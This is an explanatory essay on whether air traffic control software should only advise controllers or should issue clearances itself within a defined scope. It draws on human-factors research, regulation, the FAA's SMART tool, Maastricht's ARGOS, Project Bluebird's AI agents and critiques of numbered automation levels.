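The panel's first argument is that people are bad at watching for events that almost never happen. When software works nearly all the time, someone who only monitors it tends to relax, and then misses the rare failure or catches it late. The National Research Council cited 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people detected fewer failures of consistently reliable automation than when they did the same task themselves. The effect was greatest when people had several tasks at once, as controllers usually do.

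If a controller approved forty clearances an hour and the software got one in a thousand wrong, the controller would see a bad suggestion about once every 25 working hours. If the software made a tenth as many errors, that would become once every 250 hours. Improving the software would almost certainly reduce the total number of errors, but the controller would have less reason to expect each one that remained.

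Controllers are also less aware of the traffic when software starts actions, because people notice and remember changes they make themselves better than changes made by someone or something else. The panel based this on laboratory work, simulations and accident reports. It thought that displaying the software's actions was necessary but not enough, and that people seemed to need to make active choices to remember the state of a system. A controller who has just cleared the eastbound jet to climb is likely to remember its new level and the reason for it. If software sent the clearance, the controller has to find both on the screen.

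This evidence gives more direct support for having controllers choose an action than for having them start it. A controller who picks one of four solutions makes an active choice even if software transmits it, while one who reads out the software's only suggestion starts an action but chooses very little. The case for letting only humans start actions therefore depends partly on whether speaking a clearance makes the controller think about it, as the panel expected.

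Skills also fade when people stop using them. The panel was sure of this in general but said that nobody knew how quickly it happened in air traffic control. Some losses didn't worry the panel, such as controllers becoming slower at entering data by hand, which had not harmed safety. Losing the ability to resolve conflicts would be far more serious, and the panel pointed out that controllers might lose it by relying on good advice. Human-only initiation offers limited protection against this, because a controller could speak every clearance for ten years and rarely have to devise one.

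Practice may be a better remedy. In a 1996 flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned an automated engine-monitoring task to people for ten minutes midway through a session. Participants caught more malfunctions during that time, and they still did about 66 percent better than before for roughly 20 minutes after the automation took over again. The panel used such results to recommend considering "adaptable" automation, which users can adjust to suit their workload, wherever software takes over much of the decision-making. The experiment counts somewhat against a strict rule, since it suggests that people may keep much of the benefit by doing the task some of the time.

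The panel listed teamwork last among the things humans would lose. When one of a sector's two controllers speaks a clearance, the other can hear it and object. If software sends the clearance, each controller has to notice the message before questioning it. The software's instructions may also contradict the controller's, as happened in the 2002 Überlingen collision, when one crew followed the controller and the other followed its onboard system.

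### Recovering when the software fails

These losses matter most when the software stops working. The panel assumed that even very reliable automation, or something it depends on, would eventually fail. The cause can be ordinary. A construction worker once cut the power to New York's approach control facility with a backhoe loader, which the panel doubted any reliability analyst would have predicted.

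Gradual failures can be harder to deal with because nobody notices when they start. The panel described a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed silently because of a sensor fault and slowly took the ship off course. The crew didn't check their other sources of position, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket.

For air traffic control, the panel expressed the danger as a comparison of two times:

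safety margin = time available to recover − time needed to recover

If automation lets a centre handle more aircraft, the aircraft may fly closer together, which leaves controllers less time and fewer safe ways to solve a problem. Controllers who have been watching the software also need longer to understand the problem and may be out of practice at solving it.

With the two head-on jets, the last moment for an instruction was 4:15 on the slower estimate. Suppose the software fails silently and the controller discovers the conflict at 3:15. A controller who needs 40 seconds to find and give a solution has 20 seconds to spare, but one who needs 70 seconds is too late. The panel warned policymakers that planning around the median response time could lead to very different conclusions from planning around the slowest.

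The panel called its curve for recovery time "plausible, but hypothetical", and asked for research to quantify it. It also recommended designing systems so that recovery would not depend on skills likely to fade. A centre might do this by limiting the traffic it accepts or by installing independent backup software. The better such measures work, the less the need to recover from failures justifies having controllers start every action.

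### What the software doesn't know

The panel believed that controllers with accurate information could solve some problems much better than software, especially when the solution called for creativity or knowledge from another field. That comparison is now the weakest part of the case, because software has improved enormously since 1998. The narrower argument that software can't use information it never receives has held up better. The turbulence report in the SESAR Level 3 example was information of this kind, and a colleague's remark that a military exercise is about to end could be another example.

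False alarms provide another reason to keep a person between detecting a problem and acting on it. Designers set warning systems to miss as few dangers as possible, which means accepting some alerts about harmless situations. The panel gave an example in which one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system detects 99.9 percent of the dangerous ones but also gives an alert for 5.9 percent of the harmless ones. In a million situations, that would produce 999 correct alerts and 58,941 false ones:

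999 ÷ (999 + 58,941) ≈ 0.017

Only about one alert in 60 would be real. If software issued a clearance after every alert, nearly all of its clearances would be unnecessary, and a pilot could misunderstand any of them. A controller can check the screen and ignore a false alert. But the panel used this example to explain why people stop trusting alarms, and a controller who has dismissed 59 false alerts may also dismiss the real one. The rates are only illustrative, and a more accurate detector would weaken the argument.

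### The controllers' associations

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) represents controllers in the United States. In April 2026, its president, Nick Daniels, said that "Humans will separate airplanes" and that "Humans will be responsible for human lives," according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* (2026). His statement rules out SESAR Level 4 for separating aircraft but leaves Level 2 open, because it doesn't address whether software could transmit a clearance after a controller had approved it.

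The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has a long-standing policy on automation that the controller should keep overall control of the system and remain an active user of it, with safeguards against becoming passive. The demand for active use is close to the panel's reasoning. IFATCA also wants the law to make clear what controllers are responsible for when they work with automated systems.

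Controllers have an interest in keeping their jobs, and their associations exist partly to protect those jobs, which is a reason to check their arguments against independent evidence. But controllers also know which information never reaches the computer, and they would have to take over when it failed.

### Who is responsible for a clearance

The main aviation rules are based on the assumption that people issue clearances. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires each air traffic control unit to work out the relative positions of aircraft and issue the clearances that prevent collisions. The EU's rules of the air repeat this duty, which falls on the unit as a whole. EU licensing rules also require every controller to hold a licence with an endorsement for the sectors or positions they handle. The EU's rules for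 service providers require the organisation that runs a centre to assess the safety of system changes before using them.

Supporters of human-only initiation can argue that the person responsible for an action should have the authority to start it. Blaming a controller for a clearance that software chose and sent while they were dealing with another aircraft is much harder to justify than blaming them for one they reviewed and spoke. This is a practical concern because, at Level 2 of EASA's scale, the end user remains accountable even if the system acts by itself until the user overrides it.

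The law supports human oversight more than it supports letting only humans start actions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Software that acts until someone stops it could meet these conditions. The Act affects air traffic control mostly indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI.

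### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The largest current use of AI in US air traffic management is for managing traffic flow and does not involve clearances. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, a software company, a contract for a tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes it as part of a larger system for flow managers at the national Command Center.

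SMART predicts where traffic will exceed capacity. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). FAA staff can then consider changing schedules and routes hours or days ahead. Officials hope eventually to forecast conditions up to six months in advance (Daleo, *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*).

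The FAA also advertises SMART as a way to find "conflicts", mainly clashes between airlines' schedules, routes and the available capacity. It doesn't look for two jets about to lose separation and tell one of them to climb. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

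SMART may not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. Command Center officials pass these to towers and other facilities, where controllers can "heed or ignore" them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026). On the ten-step scale, SMART therefore only makes suggestions. The panel's test might have allowed it to do more, at least for routine departure times, because a poorly chosen time usually causes delay rather than danger.

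The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 US centres on 10 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports an FAA statement that SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day. The FAA's figures measure efficiency and provide little evidence about safety.

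Critics have focused on how quickly the FAA introduced the tool. On the day of the launch, Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, called for the FAA to suspend it and said that the agency had neither consulted nor trained controllers (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with the head of the FAA later eased some of his worries. Other critics told NPR that the project wouldn't solve air traffic control's bigger problems (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

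On 9 October, members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), said that they had seen no safety evaluations and that some staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They understood that a 90-day evaluation would precede any national expansion, but the expansion came after 50 days. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask for proof that the FAA had validated the system, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace.

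The second letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause. It attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and says the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

Most of these complaints would apply to any software introduced in a hurry, but one question in the October letter directly concerns who starts an action. The lawmakers asked whether controllers could still override a recommendation after their facility's managers had accepted it. SMART's output is only advice when it reaches the Command Center, but a controller may experience it as an order after it has passed through two sets of managers. The FAA's promise of human review doesn't specify which person makes the final decision.

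### When approval becomes a reflex

The same letter cited decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, which gets worse when people are overworked. This is a serious problem for human-only initiation. If a controller presses "accept" every time, the rule only adds a delay. In the head-on example, a reflexive click would send the eastbound jet up towards a third aircraft, just as fully automatic software would, and the controller would be easier to blame.

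The panel responded by recommending that controllers do more than click, which is mainly why it preferred speech. Its advice on risk also helps, because if software handles routine handoffs by itself, controllers have fewer prompts to approve and more attention for the clearances that matter. Supporters can add that removing approval altogether would leave controllers monitoring the software, which is the task people do worst.

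This reply depends on whether speaking makes controllers review what they are approving. People can read familiar phrases aloud without thinking, and the panel offered its advice as a design principle, without a direct test comparing spoken with one-click approval. Experiments on controllers can help settle the question.

Speaking a clearance and listening to the readback also takes longer than a click. If the difference is ten seconds, forty clearances an hour take almost seven more minutes. Supporters of the panel's advice would have to accept that extra time, and perhaps a lower limit on the number of aircraft in each sector.

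## The case for letting automation act within a defined scope

Speaking every clearance takes time, and controllers in busy sectors have little to spare. People who want software to start some actions argue that traffic is growing and that, if a controller must start every action, the controller's attention will limit how many flights a sector can hold, however good the software becomes. They therefore think software should handle routine flights on its own, under conditions that its designers set in advance, and call a controller when a flight falls outside those conditions.

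### Attention and capacity

Europe had nearly 11 million flights in 2019, a record, and by 2024 traffic in many areas had passed the 2019 level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects about 16 million flights a year by 2050, with drones and high-altitude aircraft adding to the complexity. Russia's war against Ukraine has also reduced the airspace available to civil aircraft in Europe by about 20 percent. The 2025 Master Plan concludes that new systems are arriving too slowly to keep up with traffic.

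A centre can split a crowded sector in two, but the new sector needs its own controllers. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) reports a global shortage of them. Smaller sectors also mean more handoffs. A jet at 480 knots crosses a 40-mile sector in five minutes, and two controllers have to deal with it at each boundary. Eventually the extra coordination uses up the time that splitting saved. In *Trajectory Specification Applied to Terminal Airspace*, the NASA engineer Paielli (2022) accepted that air traffic control is very difficult to automate safely but wrote that it "must be automated to increase airspace capacity".

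To illustrate how much capacity is at stake, suppose a controller can spend 45 minutes of each hour on individual flights, and that half the flights are easy and take 30 seconds each, while the other half take 90 seconds. The average is 60 seconds, so the sector can handle 45 flights an hour.

| How the sector handles easy flights | Controller's time per easy flight | Flights per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
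| The controller does everything | 30 seconds | 45 |
| The controller approves the software's solutions | 15 seconds | 51 |
| The software acts and the controller watches | 10 seconds | 54 |
| The software acts and the controller doesn't watch | 0 seconds | 60 |

Even in the last case, automating half the flights raises capacity by only a third, because the controller still handles the hard ones. Having the controller watch the software's actions instead of approving them adds only three flights an hour. The large gain comes when the controller stops looking at the easy flights, so the capacity argument is much stronger for unsupervised software than for supervised software.

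Better advice could achieve some of the same gain. If software cut the time for each hard flight from 90 seconds to 70, the sector could take 54 flights an hour with the controller still starting every action. The SESAR Joint Undertaking estimates that its modernisation programme will return 17 euros for each euro invested by 2050, but the estimate covers the whole programme and doesn't show how much of the return depends on software starting actions.

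### Why not full autonomy?

The European task force that matched the SESAR and EASA scales in 2020 judged full autonomy too risky, although growing traffic could also be an argument for removing controllers altogether. It considered three scenarios for automation, held a workshop with more than 40 participants, and favoured the middle scenario, which kept people at the centre.

Supporters of a defined scope can accept that judgement for the whole airspace but reject it for some flights. A system in charge of a few well-separated flights at night has to handle only those flights and recognise when anything else is happening. It is much easier to build and test than a system that manages all traffic and must cope with every storm, emergency and equipment failure, although recognising the unexpected may be the hardest part of its job.

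### Erzberger's Automated Airspace Concept

Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA, designed one of the best-known systems of this kind. In his Automated Airspace Concept, computers on the ground look for conflicts, work out new flight paths and send the clearances to aircraft by data link without a controller's approval. Only aircraft with the right equipment may enter the automated airspace and receive these clearances. Erzberger explained in 2006 that the ground system must first verify that a new path is safe and meets all other known constraints.

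Controllers would still talk to pilots about special requests, emergencies and data link failures. The aim was to handle two or three times the existing traffic density. One version of the design detects conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead, so it could detect the one between the two head-on jets when they were about 245 miles apart, more than twice the distance in the worked example.

The design allows a return to conventional control when traffic is light, so software would be in charge when traffic is heaviest. The extra capacity is useful then, but controllers would also find it hardest to take over, and at two or three times today's density they might not be able to. The concept therefore needs several independent layers of protection against failure.

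Erzberger acknowledged in 2006 that nobody had tested the existing methods in simulations realistic enough to show whether they could resolve the full range of conflicts that controllers routinely handle. NASA has since run simulations with controllers, but these have not led to an operational system. Paielli wrote in 2022 that humans still performed air traffic control despite major efforts to automate it.

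### ARGOS at Maastricht

The Maastricht centre's plan for automation started with the quietest hours. Its ARGOS project (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System) grew out of the idea of a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning, according to EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). The first goal was to fully automate control of basic traffic in a "perfect environment".

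A 2017 study questioned the belief that automating controllers' tasks piece by piece would eventually lead to full automation. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx describes two routes. On Path A, software gradually takes over more functions for all flights, and controllers inevitably pass through a stage in which they monitor its decisions. On Path B, software does everything for a small class of flights, and the centre then widens the class. After the study, Maastricht chose Path B to skip the monitoring stage.

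The National Research Council argued that people are bad at watching reliable automation. To avoid this problem, the Maastricht planners prefer not to ask controllers to watch it. EUROCONTROL described the controller as "barely in the loop" for basic traffic, and argued that controllers already don't follow every aircraft all the time. It also said that ARGOS would be able to bring the controller back in when necessary.

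ARGOS tries to send each flight straight to the point where it leaves the sector, let it climb early and keep it high for as long as possible. It must also keep the flight clear of all others by a margin that grows the further ahead it predicts. In Hendrickx's account, the margin is 5 miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The 2019 version required only 6.5 miles at eight minutes. The head-on jets are about seven minutes from losing separation when the example begins, so if ARGOS turned one of them, it would have to plan for a gap of nearly 8 miles.

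The software sends clearances by data link and then checks them against what the aircraft transmits. After clearing a jet to climb, it compares the cleared level with the altitude the crew have selected. When it clears a new route, it compares that route with the planned path the aircraft reports. It can therefore detect when a crew accept one level but set another, possibly before the aircraft changes altitude.

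In complex traffic, ARGOS only supports the controller, who makes the decisions. It starts clearances by itself only in basic traffic or similar conditions, and EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example. Hendrickx also expects legal responsibility to shift, with accident claims directed less at operators and more at organisations and manufacturers. Those claims would depend on whether the product was defective instead of whether a person was negligent. That would partly answer the complaint that controllers could be blamed for clearances they never saw.

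In January 2026 ARGOS was still a prototype. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) called it the closest any system had come to automating controllers' decisions, but noted it was not yet in operation. The 2019 strategy includes a concept of operations dated December 2028. ARGOS has shown that engineers can turn the idea into working software, but not that the software is safe with real aircraft.

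### Deciding which flights are routine

Path B works only if the centre can tell a routine flight from a complex one. De Rooij tested this with professional controllers from Maastricht. In a first simulator experiment, the controllers could delegate any flight to the software. The simulator suggested which flights to delegate, but the controllers mostly ignored its suggestions. Most also rejected giving the software its own sector. They preferred to divide flights by how the flights interacted.

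In another experiment, de Rooij added a single flight to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers how complex that flight was. They disagreed about some flights but reliably identified the easiest and the hardest. A centre could therefore start by automating the flights that everyone finds easy, without adjusting the system to each controller. The disagreement matters more as the centre widens the scope, because it then has to decide which flights of intermediate complexity to include.

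A flight's complexity depended mostly on whether it might come close to others. A flight can therefore stop being routine because of other traffic, for example when a nearby aircraft turns to avoid a storm. Software would have to keep checking whether each flight was still within the scope, since a label assigned when the flight entered the sector could be wrong five minutes later.

The last and most realistic experiment compared allocating flights by their interactions with a simpler method based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based method, which was also slightly more efficient. The experiment also exposed a problem with mixed conflicts, in which software controls one aircraft and a person controls the other. If the two jets were flying head-on, the software and the controller might each clear their own jet to climb. De Rooij concluded that the software should be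 able to issue the same instructions as controllers and should follow the same agreements between centres. The results suggest that software and controllers can generally share a sector, but they come from simulations with controllers from one centre.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a "digital twin", a simulation of UK airspace based on real flight data, in which AI agents can control traffic. The agents start every clearance themselves, but only for simulated aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) places the agents between EASA Levels 2 and 3, because they choose and carry out actions with some possibility of human override.

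Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on the practical exams NATS gives its trainees. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for safe, efficient paths. Each agent controlled a fictional sector in three half-hour runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. An assessor then used the reports to judge four skills.

| Agent and exam date | Skills that met the standard | Skills that fell short |
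| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk would still have failed in August, because a trainee must meet the standard in every area to pass, but it improved quickly. After the first exam, the developers changed Hawk's rules so that it found conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and the assessor noticed both changes.

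The agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments recorded no loss of separation by either. NATS teaches trainees to ensure separation, which means issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not done this, plus one unsafe clearance. In the head-on example, a climb instruction at 5:00 would keep the aircraft apart if the level change took 90 seconds, but not if it took 176. An instructor would be right to mark down that instruction even if the aircraft stayed apart.

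The exam was narrower than the one trainees take. It left out radio communication and human factors, and the agents sent instructions straight to the simulator. Limited computing power also caused some of the early weakness. In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS researcher Richard Cannon said his team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it would run in real time. Hawk's results date from August 2025, so a newer agent might well do better.

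Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that the planned next step was a live "shadow" trial in 2026. An agent would receive real-time flight data and instruct digital copies of the aircraft, so that researchers could compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only one way, so the agent could not send instructions to a real cockpit. In a rehearsal with recorded traffic, an agent ran one layer of airspace over London while human controllers ran the layer above.

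In January 2026 the team was still working on receiving live data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, a 2026 paper on the simulation, describes live deployment of the agents as beyond the project's immediate scope. In March 2026, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* still presented Bluebird as research into modelling and decision-support tools. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would take a very long time to regulate, and that the plan was to build one as an experiment and then scale back to more realistic uses.

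### What developers would have to prove

Half-hour exams can reveal poor technique, but they are far too short to reveal rare failures. If failures occur at random and testers see none in a given number of hours, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly:

3 ÷ hours tested

Three half-hour runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above two an hour. Developers would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours, an illustrative target rather than a regulator's. That is about 34 years of continuous operation in one sector, or four months in 100 sectors.

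A simulator can produce those hours quickly, but they count only if the simulated aircraft behave like real ones. Carvell and colleagues compared their simulated flights with records from the training college's own simulators. They accepted errors of up to 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, which instructors thought unlikely to change the conflicts in the exams. In the worst of the three exams, about 8 percent of aircraft exceeded those limits, and the team checked them by hand. This accuracy is good enough for an exam, but 2.5 miles is half the separation minimum.

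Shadow trials use realistic traffic but have a different weakness. Once the agent and the human controller give different instructions, the real aircraft follows the human and the digital copy follows the agent. The trial therefore can't show how the real crew would have responded to the agent's instruction, including whether they would have queried it. Only a trial in which the agent instructs real aircraft can test that. Such a trial would presumably begin with a few flights in quiet airspace and a controller ready to step in.

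Developers would also have to test whether the software can tell which flights fall within its scope. Software that handles every routine flight perfectly is still dangerous if it classifies a complex flight as routine, and tests that use only routine flights would not reveal that error.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, divides the evidence for an AI system into four parts. The last column below illustrates what each part might mean for software that clears a jet to climb.

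| Part | What it covers | For software that clears a jet to climb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness analysis | What the system does, its safety, security and ethics | State which flights it may clear and what could happen if a clearance is wrong |
| AI assurance | Training data, the learning process, robustness, and explanations for developers and for review after operations | Show that the data include heavy aircraft and strong winds, and that investigators can find out why it chose the climb |
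| Human factors | Explanations during operations, teamwork, ways of interacting, and the handling of errors and failures | Show that the controller can see the reason for the climb in time to change it |
| Safety risk mitigation | Measures against the risk that remains | Add an independent check that blocks a climb towards another aircraft |

The second part includes what EASA calls learning assurance. Engineers normally check conventional software against written requirements, but a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data, so EASA also wants evidence about the data and the training. The data must be complete and representative, and the developer must show that the model has no "unintended behaviour". EASA acknowledges that people may be unable to fully understand how such a model works, so it asks for explanations at several stages.

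The demands depend on both the level of automation and the risk. The guidance has a chapter on adjusting its objectives to each application, and Keane and colleagues note that which objectives apply depends on that level and on who uses the system. At EASA Level 1, the controller has a chance to catch a mistake before acting on it. EASA Level 2 adds the problem of shared authority. At EASA Level 3, the developer's evidence and the system's monitoring have to replace much of what an attentive controller would have done.

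Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft, covers that last step. With remote oversight, the developer would have to show that the alert reaches a person early enough. With delegated oversight, the monitoring system would need its own convincing evidence. That system would be of little use if it relied on the same faulty radar data as the automation it monitors.

The specifications EASA proposed in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07, would give developers firmer requirements than the concept papers do. The UK has its own regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, but Keane and colleagues used the EASA guidance for Bluebird because they expect British guidance to be similar.

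Rules for AI can be a poor fit for a system that starts actions, such as ARGOS. Carvell and colleagues describe its solution methods as heuristics, or practical rules, rather than state-of-the-art AI. Hendrickx mentions machine learning for predicting climb rates and speeds, and planned to use the existing certification process. The 2024 guidance covers only machine learning, and one of its worked cases concerns climb and descent rates. It could therefore apply to the part of ARGOS that predicts a climb but not to the part that sends the clearance. EASA's broader definition of AI includes systems based on logic and knowledge, so later guidance may cover that part too.

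### When the software calls for help

Opponents reply that software with a defined scope handles the easy work and leaves the controller to step in when something has gone wrong, by which time the controller has lost track of the flight. De Rooij's thesis opens with a warning from the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock that people who are "rarely required to respond" will "rarely respond when required".

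Supporters of Path B answer that controllers would handle complex flights all day, which would keep their skills in use and their attention on the traffic. Hendrickx also suggests that automating routine work would free time for simulator training. These are good answers to the worry about fading skills, but they are less convincing on awareness, since a busy, skilled controller may still know nothing about the flight that the software has just handed back.

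The answer also relies on the same freed time as the capacity argument. If software takes over half the flights and traffic stays the same, the controller has time to spare for an unexpected call. Planners can use some or all of that time to accept more traffic instead, but whatever they use is no longer available for unexpected calls.

Calls may also come in groups, because a thunderstorm or a data link failure could put every automated flight in the sector out of scope at once. If the software hands back 15 flights and the controller needs 20 seconds to take in each one, the controller needs five minutes to take in all of them. With the head-on jets, five minutes after the software found the conflict would have been too late. A centre could cap the number of automated flights at what its controllers could take back in time, but then human attention would again limit how much traffic the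 sector could hold.

A better reply is to make the handover less urgent. If the software issued only clearances that kept aircraft apart without further instructions, its flights would stay separated for a while after it stopped, and the controller could take them back one by one. NATS instructors require trainees to issue clearances this way, and Hawk had not met that standard by August 2025. The approach also has limits, because aircraft eventually reach the edge of the sector or need to descend, and a storm can make a safe path unusable.

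Limiting automation to Maastricht's quiet hours avoids most of these difficulties. With few aircraft in the sector, a controller could take them all back quickly, and the gaps between them would leave time to do it. Automation at night could also relieve controllers of dull work and give the centre experience with the software, but sectors already have enough capacity then. The extra capacity that Europe wants would come only from extending the scope into the busy part of the day, when a handover is hardest.

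## The case against numbered levels

People who want controllers to start every action and people who want software to start some of them can both state their position as a level on a scale. Some engineers and psychologists object to the scale itself. They argue that asking "which level?" distracts designers from more important decisions.

For *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy". It found them "not particularly helpful" for design and recommended that the military stop using the levels. The board was writing about drones and other unmanned vehicles, and later critics drew on robots and nuclear plants. A controller handles many aircraft at once, each with its own crew, so the objections may not all apply to air traffic control.

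### One number for many tasks

Software in a control centre may offer a handoff to the next sector while the controller speaks every clearance. On the ten-step scale, the handoff could be at step 7 and the clearances at step 1. An average of the two would be meaningless, and using the higher number would make the work of keeping aircraft apart seem much more automated than it is. The board found the same problem in military systems, which can be at several levels at once.

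A single number also combines what a machine can do with what people let it do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), call these self-sufficiency and self-directedness. They give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, whose engineers let them do less by themselves than they could because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. The opposite mismatch, which they call over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

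Air traffic control software can be given more freedom than its ability justifies, or less. Hawk, the Project Bluebird agent, fell short on safety in its August 2025 exam, so letting it control real traffic at that point would have been over-trust. A centre might also have software that solves conflicts better than most controllers but only let it make suggestions. The SESAR scale mostly records how much freedom the software has, so a simple program that handles a few flights at night could be at Level 4 while a far more capable advisory tool is at Level 1.

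### High automation and high human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and says good design can often achieve a lot of both. A lift, for example, is highly automated, but its passengers choose the floor and firefighters can override it.

One of Shneiderman's more detailed examples is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. In the design he prefers, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and software chooses the dose and prevents an overdose. The patient starts each dose even though most of the process is automated.

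SESAR Level 2, as the 2020 Master Plan defined it, could work in much the same way, with the controller giving the command and software doing the rest. A system can therefore be highly automated even if only humans may start an action. The 2025 SESAR scale also partly allows for this, since the controller keeps full authority up to Level 2.

The comparison is less helpful for a whole sector. Shneiderman's pump design includes a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps, and a controller with a full sector is in some ways more like those staff than like the patient. Controllers can closely control each clearance only if they have time to attend to it. Capacity increases most when they stop looking at easy flights, but it is then hard to claim that those flights are under high human control.

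Shneiderman accepts that some machines, such as airbags, must act before a person could intervene. He also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two designers could place the same tool at different points on his diagram, just as they could disagree about its level on a numbered scale.

### A ladder to climb

Numbering levels from low to high suggests that higher is better. According to the board, Thomas Sheridan's original levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given time. Military planners turned them into roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. The board thought this led engineers to add functions to the machine without asking what the people and the machine needed to achieve together. The resulting systems coped badly with unexpected events and needed extra staff to make up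 for what they couldn't do.

The board reported that 170 people might support a single drone patrol, and it linked this figure to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 drone orbits to 85 around the clock. The figure is better evidence that organisations use up any capacity they gain than that numbered levels cause bad designs. Bradshaw and colleagues cite this tendency as the "law of stretched systems". An air traffic control centre faces the same risk if it uses the time automation saves to accept more traffic.

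The European ATM Master Plan is the kind of roadmap the board criticised, with SESAR levels as its targets. A level is a poor target if Europe wants more capacity. In the earlier example of a sector with easy and hard flights, better advice on the hard ones raised capacity as much as letting software act on the easy ones while the controller watched. A target for flights per hour, with a safety condition, would let centres choose either method.

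In fairness to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, its plan doesn't treat full automation as the goal.

Numbered levels also suggest that a centre must pass through the middle levels to reach the higher ones. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024), a study by researchers in Delft and Maastricht, argues against automating one function after another for all flights. Under that approach, the software and the controller work in series, with one waiting for or checking the other. A controller who has to judge whether a proposed solution is feasible may repeat most of the analysis, and can take longer than if they had found a solution themselves. The study compares this to an experienced controller sitting beside a trainee.

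It proposes dividing the flights between software and controller instead, as the ARGOS planners do. This is a good reason not to treat SESAR Level 2 as a compulsory stage. The SESAR scale can still describe the result if the number applies to each flight rather than to the whole centre.

### Work that changes level within minutes

Even a single flight may not stay at one level of automation for long. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) reports that controllers in de Rooij's first simulator experiment delegated most flights to the software, but only after giving them a direct, conflict-free route. They kept control of flights that needed a new flight level or an unusual route.

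If a jet is in a sector for five minutes, and the controller spends the first minute clearing its path and then delegates the flight to software, the software is in charge for the other four. No single level of automation describes that whole flight, let alone the sector, because the level applies only at a particular moment.

Airlines had similar trouble with rigid levels. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a 2013 FAA working group's report on several airlines that had written fixed levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in many combinations, which didn't form a single sequence from low to high. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

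The 2025 SESAR scale does allow operation to revert from Level 4 to Level 3 when the controller intervenes. But the two levels describe only the arrangement before and after the change, so a centre could classify its system correctly at both and still have designed the handover badly. When the eastbound crew refuse the climb in the head-on example, the controller needs to know which jet the software still controls, what the software has already tried and how much time remains.

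### Who tells whom

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people can work well with a machine only if they can observe, understand and predict what it does. One of them, David Woods, calls capable machines that don't communicate what they are doing "strong silent automation". SESAR Level 4 is silent by definition within its scope. That may be harmless for an isolated flight, but it is more dangerous if the software is about to send a jet to the same flight level that the controller has chosen for another aircraft. The automation level would be the same whether the display showed the software's plan a minute before it sent the message or only afterwards.

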